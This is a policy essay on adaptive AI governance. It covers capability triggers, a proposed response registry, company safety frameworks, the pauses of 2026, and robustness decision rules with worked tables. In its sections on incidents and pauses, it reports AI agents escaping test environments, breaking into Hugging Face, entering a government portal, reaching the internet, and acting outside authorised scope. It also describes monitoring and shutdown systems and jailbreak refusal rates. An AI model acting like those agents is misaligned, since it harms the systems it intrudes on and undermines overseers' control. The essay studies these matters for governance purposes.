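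Another trigger is several AI companies reporting that AI writes most of their research code. The outlook already cites a news report that AI generates most of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, but it does not explain whether "research code" differs from code in general, so it is unclear whether the trigger has been reached. This vagueness does little harm in the outlook, but if the trigger required a company to pause, the company would have reason to dispute the definition in court.

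These triggers change the institute's forecast without starting any policy. For example, a major safety incident makes the plateau more likely, presumably because it would slow the use of AI. In a release rule, the same incident would be a reason to tighten safeguards. The outlook does link its 33 proposed measures to its three speeds. Twenty are "no-regret" measures worth taking at any speed, eight are for continued or accelerated progress, and five are for acceleration only.

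One of those five is a mechanism for responding quickly to unexpected jumps in AI capability. It is useful mainly because it shortens lead time, so a government that builds it only after progress has accelerated loses most of the benefit. It would make more sense as a no-regret measure.

The outlook also shows how a signpost can go out of date even while people monitor it. The institute's experts last reviewed the page on August 6, 2026, seven months after METR published the much faster estimate of 89 days. The page still uses METR's seven-month doubling time to project that AI will complete two-week tasks by 2029. A government that took its doubling time from the outlook would set the trigger in the 40-hour example at about 12 hours instead of 5 or 2.3.

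### Triggers for jobs and taxes

The measures that the outlook reserves for acceleration include a plan for emergency retraining and support if AI displaces many workers quickly, and emergency revenue measures in case labour tax receipts fall rapidly. The outlook does not specify how many job losses or how large a fall in receipts should activate these measures, and none of its triggers for revising probabilities concerns jobs or taxes.

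Suppose a finance ministry can cope with a 10 percent fall in payroll tax receipts, receipts are falling by 4 percentage points a year, and a replacement tax takes two years to pass and collect. Because the decline is steady instead of doubling, the ministry can subtract the 8 points it expects to lose during those two years, so it must start work on the new tax when receipts are down 2 percent. If tax statistics arrive six months late, the trigger drops to zero, and the ministry has to start while the statistics still show no decline.

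An ordinary recession could also cause a 2 percent fall. But a recession also reduces economic output, whereas in the outlook AI raises output and reduces receipts from taxes on labour. The ministry could therefore monitor payroll tax receipts as a share of output, adjusted for changes in tax rates. Haasnoot and colleagues call a processed measure like this a derivative signpost. It would cause fewer false alarms but would still be slow, so the ministry might draft the tax as a first action and use the signpost only to decide when to introduce it.

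### A registry of planned responses

Acting on a trigger may also depend on decisions by several organisations. For example, a regulator's pause might require cloud companies to stop running a model. If their contracts promise customers 90 days' notice, the regulator's lead time cannot be shorter than 90 days, and the regulator may not learn this until the crisis. Mengesha's proposed Scenario Response Registry is meant to reveal such problems beforehand.

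A public authority would run the registry, and an independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file plans in a standard format. Each plan would list the triggers for action, the steps the organisation would take and the resources it had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between plans. The scenarios could be public, while the plans might be open only to the organisations involved.

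Mengesha gives several reasons why organisations do too little of this planning. The benefits are spread across society, but the costs fall on companies that must slow down or pay for standby capacity. Companies also gain from keeping their intentions vague, because a published trigger limits their freedom in dealing with competitors and regulators. Choosing good signposts takes work at the start, and keeping them current takes money and skilled staff for years. Without that investment, monitoring shrinks to occasional check-ins that are useless as early warnings.

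The registry would be designed to change these incentives. Organisations with better plans could receive lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. They could also post a bond that they would forfeit if they failed to act when their own trigger was reached. The bond would create an obligation to act, which Walker and colleagues' planning steps lack, but it would have to be large. A company that would lose $200 million a month during a six-month pause would save $1.1 billion by forfeiting a $100 million bond instead of pausing. Bonds also give companies a reason to file triggers they expect never to reach, so the panel would need to judge whether each trigger left enough lead time.

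Mengesha cites laboratory games about climate change in which cooperation collapsed when players did not know where a catastrophic threshold lay, even though they preferred to cooperate. Mengesha expects AI companies to face the same problem. A registry would reduce their uncertainty about how others will respond, but not about where the dangerous level of capability is. Companies with very different beliefs about that level might file very different triggers, and the most cautious company would then have to act alone.

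Mengesha acknowledges that the registry could also fail if its scenarios leave out the crisis that actually happens, if participants mistake a filed plan for real preparation, or if companies promise responses that they have neither the staff nor the intention to carry out. Mengesha's minimum requirements for a useful registry include a set of scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans, and regular exercises, which would expose some of these empty promises.

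## How capability thresholds have worked in practice

AI companies already run a kind of adaptive policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, reports that Anthropic published the first framework of capability thresholds in September 2023 and that eleven other companies have followed. The thresholds are triggers, and the safeguards tied to them are prepared responses. The companies seldom cite the literature on deep uncertainty, but outsiders such as Mengesha have drawn the connection. Companies have used these frameworks on real AI models, though nobody appears to have tested one across an ensemble of futures.

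### The triggers on paper

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At "Critical", the safeguards must also work during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. A model is Critical for cyberattacks if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, describes this threshold as sounding extremely high. It also describes how strong the safeguards against misuse must be at the High level as very unclear.

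Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" and runs early-warning tests designed to raise an alert before a model reaches one. Google's 2025 technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models recorded such an alert for cyberattack capability, and the company responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks every leading developer should do:

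| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current protections or stronger ones | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| AI significantly helps expert-backed teams to make new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Extend the current protections to more uses and advise policymakers on early detection | Make the same case for well-funded attackers |
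| AI that an organisation relies on could commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe likelier | Report on its systems' abilities and behaviour, and on how it monitors them | Make a strong case that AI will not commit such sabotage |
| AI can replace the company's researchers, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Log and analyse all critical development work, research stronger security, and publish reports with outside review | Make a strong case that neither top-tier states nor company insiders could use the AI to cause a catastrophe, and that the AI will not cause one itself |

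The middle column contains no promise to stop. Anthropic has since changed the policy twice more, and the May 2026 version redefined the threshold for new weapons.

The European Union's AI Act uses computing power as its signpost. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model reaches that threshold, or after learning that it will. The Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and can also classify models below it as posing systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk.

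A developer can estimate its computing needs before training starts, so this trigger can give an earlier warning than any test of a finished model. But as algorithms improve, the same amount of computing produces more capable models. In an example in Anthropic's policy, algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After two years at that rate, 10^25 operations would train a model as capable as one that had needed 9 × 10^25, and the Commission would have to lower the threshold to about 1.1 × 10^24 to keep catching models of the same ability.

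Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) describes a US executive order that tells federal agencies to develop a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", so outsiders cannot see the threshold. Developers can give the government up to 30 days of access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The programme is voluntary, so reaching the threshold does not oblige a company to do anything.

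Mengesha credits the companies' frameworks with clear triggers and named decision-making bodies, but points out that they treat each hazard separately. The frameworks have no trigger for a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of a biology laboratory, or for a model that copies itself to outside computers but then fails to improve itself.

### OpenAI reaches its highest level

The first time OpenAI triggered a cyber threshold, it caused little disruption. As a precaution, the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as having High cyber capability in February 2026 and released it with extra safeguards. Treating an uncertain result as positive is an easy choice at this level because the company can still sell the model.

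On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed the designation. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. Two days later, and 27 days after the first warning, OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

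The trigger led OpenAI to act quickly on a suspicion, which it published within a day, and to accept delays to a valuable product. However, the warning came too late for the intended response, because safeguards at the Critical level have to work during development and Astra was already well into development on August 7. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still waiting for adequate security on August 18. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, three weeks after the warning.

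OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, so it had time to prepare. If it had started building the Critical safeguards when it first treated a model as High, it would have had about six months to build them instead of none.

OpenAI also had to decide whether the finished safeguards were good enough. It reports that in one set of tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve therefore got past the model's own refusals, though OpenAI also uses filters and monitoring. OpenAI, which stood to earn money from the release, judged that these safeguards made the risk small enough.

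The framework has no level above Critical, so it has no trigger for a model more dangerous than Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023.

### Anthropic drops a pledge to pause

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. One threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that a model would pursue harmful goals of its own.

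On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. But it added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, which is a sensible approach when nobody can clearly tell whether a threshold has been crossed.

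Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It removed AI R&D-4, kept only a higher threshold based on doubling the pace of AI progress, and dropped the language that implied it would pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes this as a shift from a binary trigger to more flexible responses.

Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its policy was that a company pausing alone could leave less careful developers in the lead. Williams and Freund add that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring a threshold reached, since doing so would have required very expensive safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been free to revise its commitments and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar ones.

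The history supports Karnofsky on this. Williams and Freund found that the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", but the second version allowed this whenever a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. For more than a year, therefore, the pledge had been weaker than many readers believed. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They still think the old pledge did some good, because breaking it would have attracted public scrutiny and keeping it would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously.

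Planners who use adaptive policies expect to revise their triggers, so revision alone is not a sign of failure. The timing is troubling, however, because Anthropic removed a trigger just when it was struggling to show that the trigger had not been reached. The same company also read the signpost and rewrote the rule. In April it also clarified that doubling the pace of progress refers to AI's overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress, so AI would probably reach the clarified threshold later than one based on productivity. Anthropic regards this as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy.

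An earlier change had a similar effect. In its 2024 review, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. If time horizons double every four months, they grow about 1.7-fold in three months and 2.8-fold in six. Anthropic also admitted in the review that some tests had not established the policy's required safety margin, a sixfold increase in the scale of training, because nobody could predict that far ahead with confidence.

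### Signposts that stopped giving readings

Several thresholds became hard to use because AI systems became too capable for the tests to measure. METR can estimate a system's time horizon only if it has enough tasks that the system fails, and its existing tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. If the longest time horizon of any system was 16 hours in March and kept doubling every four months, it passed the 40-hour level from the earlier example around August, but no published measurement could have confirmed this.

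Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score gives only a lower bound on a model's capability. OpenAI was also concerned that material from the test may have reached the model during training. The company built a replacement test from 20 more recent flaws and relied partly on experts for the final judgment.

Anthropic's remaining research threshold has a different weakness. Even METR, an outside evaluator with unusual access, could not show whether the company had crossed it, because the range around METR's November estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic runs from well below the threshold of 2 to well above it.

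OpenAI has since proposed another signpost. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want shared standards that limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before a model passes each limit. Altman and Brockman would base the limits on perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely pieces.

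Perplexity has no ceiling, unlike scores on a fixed set of tasks, but companies cannot easily compare their results because perplexity depends on how a model splits up text. Suppose two models give the same passage the same overall probability, 1 in 2^300. A model that splits the passage into 100 pieces has a perplexity of 2^3, or 8, while one that splits it into 150 pieces has a perplexity of 2^2, or 4, although it predicts the passage no better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that results are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own models' scores to encourage a common measure, but outsiders cannot verify them.

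### What actually stopped work

Most of the pauses in 2026 came from something other than a capability threshold:

| What set it off | What the company did |
|---|---|
| In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| In late July, Anthropic reported two incidents, including unauthorised actions by its model Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks |
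| In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical | OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules |
| In September, an OpenAI model in training got access to the internet | OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days |
| In the autumn, GPT-6.1 Astra did not meet OpenAI's safety standards | OpenAI held the model back |
| In November, Anthropic wanted its safety measures to keep up with development | Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the first stage of training for others by six weeks |

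Only the August pause of work on Astra resulted from a capability threshold in a published framework. The July and September pauses followed incidents, which are performance signposts, so they came after the dangerous behaviour had occurred. Reuters reported in September that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, so the problem in that case was the model's behaviour more than its abilities.

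Anthropic's pauses are the most surprising, since in February it had dropped its pledge to pause. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the first, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the second. The April version of the company's policy had left it free to pause whenever it saw fit. According to InfoCom, Anthropic attributes the six-week delay to its own judgment and not to any safety incident. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, still calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole infeasible and undesirable, but argues for slowing down enough to do it safely.

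These pauses are evidence that a company may stop even when no written rule forces it to. But without a written trigger, others cannot predict when a company will pause. OpenAI complained that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other companies applied comparable standards. It would have known more if they had published their triggers, and Mengesha's proposed registry is meant to provide that information.

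OpenAI has started to make stopping the default instead, so that work can stop without anyone having to notice that a signpost has reached a certain value. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any major run of reinforcement learning, the training in which a model learns from rewards. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to release. The difficulty is then in judging the documents. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

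### From incident to response

Three OpenAI incidents show how long it took the company to notice that something had gone wrong:

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent entered an Australian government portal | June 18 | August | Six weeks or more |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | Seven to nine days |
| A model in training reached the internet | September 20 | September 20 | 15 minutes or less |

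Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, disclosed it on July 16, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI told the Australian government about the portal on September 10, 84 days after the agent entered it. OpenAI had known for 10 to 40 of those days, depending on when in August it found out. Better monitoring would not have shortened that part of the delay, which depended on people deciding to tell the government.

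Detection has improved a great deal. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack with its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their isolated test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This test favoured the system, because OpenAI designed it after studying that attack. The September incident is better evidence because it was new. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

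OpenAI's procedure for these alerts resembles the adaptive plans in the deep-uncertainty literature more closely than any capability threshold does. A monitor checks a model's actions and reasoning, and pages the safety, security and research teams if it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A system called Control Room then stops the model within 35 seconds. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* adds that if Control Room fails, all requests to the models it covers are blocked until it works again.

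The plan has a signpost, a trigger, a prepared response, people who are expected to act and a deadline. In the replayed attack, the whole sequence would have taken about one of the 30 available hours. The plan is also much easier to follow than a capability threshold, because a false alarm interrupts a training run rather than delaying a product for months. However, OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and warns customers that similar checks may sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

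The monitoring cannot show how many earlier incidents went unnoticed. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported further cases on September 16. In November, California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", a figure no court has yet tested.

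The companies decided on every pause in the table above. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees its work. The team that assessed catastrophic risks may have lost some of its standing just before the thresholds mattered most. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of the team's disbandment in July, which OpenAI disputes. At Anthropic, a trust meant to represent the public benefit has been able to request outside review of the company's risk reports since April.

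OpenAI has agreed to let four outside evaluators, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, examine its models and training from inside the company and publish reports. The evaluators can show whether OpenAI interpreted a signpost correctly, but OpenAI still decides whether to stop a training run. Altman and Brockman's proposal for shared limits would not necessarily change that, since it leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

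## How the choice of robustness rule changes the recommended policy

A company or government with the power to stop the release of an AI model needs a way to turn a policy's results in many futures into one decision. Analysts use a robustness rule for this. Three rules are common, and they can lead to three different recommendations from the same scores in the invented table of release policies, which only illustrates the arithmetic. The completed computer studies described below compare such rules for water supply and floods.

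### Three rules and one table

Let S(a, f) be the score of policy a in future f.

- Maximin picks the policy with the best worst case. It looks for the largest value of min S(a, f), where the minimum runs over all the futures.
- Minimax regret, the rule from the earlier example, looks for the smallest value of max R(a, f) over all the futures. Here R(a, f) is the regret, max S(k, f) − S(a, f), where the maximum runs over every policy k on the list.
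- Satisficing picks the policy that is good enough in the most futures. Someone sets a bar B, and the rule looks for the largest share of futures in which S(a, f) ≥ B.

The table has four futures: slow progress with a mild hazard, fast progress with a mild hazard, slow progress with a severe hazard, and fast progress with a severe hazard. The scores, in that order, are 90, 100, 70 and 0 for the developer's own tests; 80, 75, 65 and 25 for the independent test; and 50, 40, 60 and 45 for the pause above a capability threshold.

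| Policy | Worst score | Largest regret | Futures scoring 70 or more | Futures scoring 40 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | 0 | 45 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Independent test | 25 | 25 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Pause | 40 | 60 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Recommended policy | Pause | Independent test | Developer's own tests | Pause |

Maximin selects the pause because its lowest score across futures is higher than any other policy's, while minimax regret ranks it last because its maximum regret is the largest. Under satisficing, the case for the pause depends on the threshold. The pause is the only policy that meets a threshold of 40 in every future, but it doesn't meet a threshold of 70 in any of them.

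### The value judgment in each rule

Maximin compares policies only by their worst scores. Suppose the developer improved its tests so that they scored 39 instead of 0 when progress is fast and the hazard severe. Maximin would still recommend the pause, because the pause's worst score is 40. The official would give up 40, 60 and 10 points in the other three futures to raise the worst score by one point. The worst cases also involve different harms, a severe hazard under testing and useful products kept off the market under the pause.

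Minimax regret counts a point of forgone benefit the same as a point lost to a disaster. The pause's largest regret, 60, comes from those missing products. Many people would give the disaster more weight, just as they judge a doctor who harms a patient more harshly than one who fails to offer an optional treatment. Suppose an official multiplies regret in the two mild futures, where it is mostly lost benefit, by a weight w. The independent test remains the choice until w falls to one third. Below that, the pause has the smallest maximum regret. Two officials who both use minimax regret can therefore choose different policies if they weight lost benefit differently.

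Under satisficing, the recommended policy depends on the threshold for a good enough outcome. With a threshold between 25 and 40, the pause is the only policy that meets it in all four futures. Between 45 and 65, the developer's own tests and the independent test tie, each meeting it in three futures. Just above 65, the developer's own tests are the sole choice. The independent test is not the sole choice at any threshold, although it is the choice under minimax regret.

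People also differ over whose needs the bar should reflect. A company with a product to sell may find any score below 70 unacceptable, while a hospital that could suffer a cyberattack may care only about avoiding very low scores. A regulator can set several bars at once, such as requiring that harm stay below a limit, that testing take no more than four months, and that at least five companies be able to afford the testing. A policy would pass in a given future only if it met all three.

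As in scenario discovery, a narrow miss counts the same as a catastrophe. An official comparing two policies across thousands of futures might see only that both pass in 92 percent of them, even if one policy's failures are narrow and the other's are catastrophic. Setting a second, much lower bar for catastrophic results and reporting it separately would show this difference.

### What water planners found when they compared rules

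In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) ranked the options in three planning problems using each of ten rules. The first problem was Adelaide's water supply, with 72 plans and 125 futures. The second had 19 operating policies and 28 futures for Lake Como in Italy, where managers must balance flood protection against irrigation. The third was a hypothetical river modelled on part of the Rhine delta, with 11 plans and 3,000 futures.

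For each pair of rules, they calculated how often both rules ranked two options in the same order. The "average" rule in the table treats all futures as equally likely and picks the option with the highest mean score.

| Share of option pairs ranked the same way | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Model river, damage | Model river, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
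| Maximin and average | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Minimax regret and average | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |

In four of the five columns, the choice among these rules would hardly matter. Adelaide is the exception because many plans had zero reliability in the worst future. Maximin ranked those plans as equal while the other rules distinguished them, so part of the disagreement consists of ties rather than reversals. Some less common rules disagreed far more. One, which measures how peaked the distribution of results is, agreed with maximin on only 8 percent of Adelaide's pairs. The comparison leaves out satisficing, so it doesn't show the effect of changing the threshold a plan must meet.

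McPhail and colleagues explain when to expect robustness rules to disagree. If one option beats another in every future, all the rules that reward good performance rank the two the same way. RAND's automated-vehicle study found this pattern over the long run. Rules conflict when the better option depends on the future, especially if the rules are based on different futures. In the release table, each policy beats its stricter alternative in three futures and loses to it when progress is fast and the hazard severe. Disputes over rules are therefore likely in any AI decision where caution gives worse results in most futures but better results in a few.

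*How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015), by Herman, Reed and colleagues, uses satisficing in a study of water utilities in the Research Triangle region of North Carolina. It reports that methodological choices led to substantially different plans. These choices include how analysts generate options and sample futures as well as how they measure robustness, so the rule is responsible for only part of the difference.

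Reed and Herman (2016), in *Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change*, isolate the effect of the rule more clearly. The utilities wanted reliability above 99 percent, water restrictions in fewer than 20 percent of years, and worst-case costs below 5 percent. Of the measures compared, only satisficing on all three requirements together selected a plan that met them. This is partly to be expected, because that measure scores plans on meeting exactly those requirements. But it shows that a regret measure can lead planners to a plan that falls short of what the utilities asked for.

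Robustness rules do not always conflict. McPhail and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Lempert and Collins in which maximising expected value, taking precautions and minimising regret gave similar results. A government that has an ensemble for an AI decision should check whether the rules disagree before debating them at length.

### Why settle for good enough

RDM's developers have often recommended satisficing under deep uncertainty. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines that advice through philosophical argument and includes no new computer study.

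*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes robust satisficing as deciding what outcome would be good enough, then looking for the option that produces it under the widest set of circumstances. The main reason to do this is that the best policy under one guess at the probabilities may be disastrous under others that the evidence does not rule out. Rules such as maximin also avoid relying on one guess, but they choose based only on the most extreme case, as in the example where one point in the worst case outweighed 110 points elsewhere. Mogensen and Thorstad think moderate cases should count too.

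Writers on robust decision making (RDM) tend to run together different versions of satisficing. An analyst can count the futures in which a policy is good enough, or count the probability estimates under which its average result is good enough. In either version, "good enough" can mean meeting a fixed threshold or having a small enough regret.

Philosophers sometimes illustrate the version that counts probability estimates with an imaginary committee whose members each hold a different estimate. The committee has one member for every probability of the worst future from 0 to 100 percent, and all members treat the other three futures as equally likely. Each member can vote for the policy with the highest average score under their own estimate, or approve every policy whose average reaches a set threshold.

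| How members vote | Developer's own tests | Independent test | Pause | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the best policy only | 35% | 19% | 46% | Pause |
| For any policy averaging 46 or more | 47% | 57% | 80% | Pause |
| For any policy averaging 50 or more | 42% | 48% | 0% | Independent test |
| For any policy averaging 60 or more | 31% | 28% | 0% | Developer's own tests |

Mogensen and Thorstad call voting only for the best policy robust optimising. It raises one of their two challenges to satisficing, which is to explain why anyone should prefer a policy that is often good enough to one that is often best. They answer that voting only for the best splits the vote. In their example, 60 percent of a committee prefers a carbon tax combined with a subsidy and 40 percent prefers a tax alone. If the options include two versions of the combined policy, with a larger and a smaller subsidy,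 its supporters split 30 to 30 and the tax alone wins, although nobody has changed their mind.

The release table has the same weakness. If officials listed a lenient and a strict pause, and each was best for half of the members who now back the pause, the developer's own tests would win with 35 percent. With approval voting, members could support both pauses, so listing a second version would not hurt the first. The difference matters because analysts can divide almost any policy into as many versions as they like.

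The defence works only if the score a policy needs to pass stays fixed. If a policy counts as good enough when its regret is 25 or less, the independent test passes in all four futures and wins. Adding a worldwide ban on advanced models, which scores 55 in the worst future and 10 in the others, raises the independent test's regret in the worst future from 20 to 30. The independent test then passes in only three futures and ties with the developer's own tests, even though the ban itself cannot win.

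Mogensen and Thorstad therefore reject the regret version, which is the usual one in RDM. Lempert and his co-authors had defended it by arguing that decision-makers want to avoid looking foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that an outcome can be catastrophic even if nobody could have prevented it, such as a runaway greenhouse effect that makes the planet uninhabitable.

This objection is especially important for AI. If every policy in the release table scored 5 in the worst future, none would have any regret there. The developer's own tests would then have no regret in any of the four futures, and minimax regret would recommend them even though one future ends in disaster. Under a fixed minimum score of 40, all three policies would fail in that future, and officials would know to look for a fourth.

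Head-to-head votes, like approval voting, avoid splitting the vote, but they don't require anyone to set a bar. In these votes, the independent test beats the developer's own tests with 65 percent and the pause with 54 percent. Mogensen and Thorstad consider such methods the strongest remaining obstacle to justifying satisficing. The table of votes supports their concern, since raising the bar from 46 to 60 makes each of the three policies win in turn.

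### A hidden probability

Their other challenge is that counting futures or estimates may bring back the probabilities that RDM is supposed to avoid. To find that a policy is good enough in "most" cases, an analyst has to decide how much each case counts. Counting all cases equally treats them as equally likely. Satisficing across futures ranks policies in the same order as maximising expected value does when all futures are equally likely, a good-enough result is worth 1 and any other result is worth 0.

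If the committee's members count equally, their average estimate of the worst future's probability is 50 percent. The statistician Leonard Savage argued that someone who is unsure which probability is right, and puts odds on the candidates, has to act on the average weighted by those odds. An official who claims to have no view about the worst future, but gives every estimate from 0 to 100 percent the same weight, would then be acting as if its probability were 50 percent, a figure few AI forecasters would accept.

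Mogensen and Thorstad suggest, as a possible way out, that the evidence may be too vague for any single probability to be right. The committee's members would then be different ways of reading the same vague evidence, and counting them would be like counting votes instead of estimating which member is correct. But they question how persuasive this is, partly because writers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which implies that correct ones exist.

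The escape also fails for the version that RDM analysts usually use, because exactly one future will happen, so giving each future a weight looks very much like giving it a probability. Analysts can avoid the problem by reporting only the conditions under which a policy fails, as they do in scenario discovery, instead of ranking policies by how many futures they pass. Maximin and minimax regret also avoid it because neither counts futures, but then a single extreme future can decide the result. Any rule that takes moderate futures into account requires somebody to decide how much weight to give them.

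There is also little evidence that any of these rules leads to better decisions. Lempert and his colleagues wrote in 2006 that this needs empirical testing. Mogensen and Thorstad note that the tools are new and the policies play out over decades, so nobody has yet seen the results. Studies of RDM have so far examined how decision-makers use and regard it. The case for satisficing therefore rests mainly on intuitions about which choices are sensible.

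### Showing officials the choice

The strongest reply is that a robustness rule is a stated choice, which analysts can vary and show to the people deciding. Lempert and his co-authors wrote in 2006 that "RDM does not determine the best strategy" and described it as a way to reduce a complicated problem to a few important trade-offs. Lempert also argued against Mogensen and Thorstad that RDM studies can compare several rules on the same problem. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, similarly finds that applied methods often have no clear decision rule because they mainly help people set up the decision.

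RAND's *Are Robustness Measures Robust?* criticises attempts to treat robustness as one number to maximise. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, a short piece from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes an analysis of flood walls in which planners could use several criteria, such as avoiding regret and minimising the probability of flooding.

Unlike a single forecast that gives an official only the policy with the highest expected value, the table of three rules shows how the recommendation changes with the official's attitude to the worst case. Recommending the pause depends on giving the worst case great weight or accepting a low bar, and recommending the developer's own tests depends on tolerating disaster in one of four futures.

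Mogensen and Thorstad argue that analysts cannot fully separate setting up a decision from making it, because they need some idea of a good decision to know what information to emphasise. Scenario discovery, for example, depends on somebody's definition of failure. Helgeson describes a study of Boston's water supply that divided all future climates into those where the system was at least 95 percent reliable and those where it was not. The division reflects the priorities of whoever chose 95 percent, and a planner who would accept 90 percent would need a new analysis.

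So the reply holds only if analysts vary the rule and repeat the search with different definitions of failure. For a release decision, they could publish the recommended policy under each rule, the range of thresholds over which each policy comes out best, and the weight on lost benefits at which the recommendation changes. This would fit on one page for the three policies in the invented table.

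Publishing every result also lets each interested party pick the rule that favours it. A developer would argue for a bar of 70, and a group campaigning for a pause would argue for maximin. A government can limit this by announcing its rule and its bar before it sees any scores, then publishing the results under the other rules as well. If the minister later departs from the announced rule, they will have to justify the change to people who can see which policy that rule recommended.

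## Who chooses the futures and the measures of success

After a government announces its robustness rule, somebody still has to choose the futures and decide what the scores measure. Either choice can change the recommended policy, even if the rule stays the same.

### Weights that nobody stated

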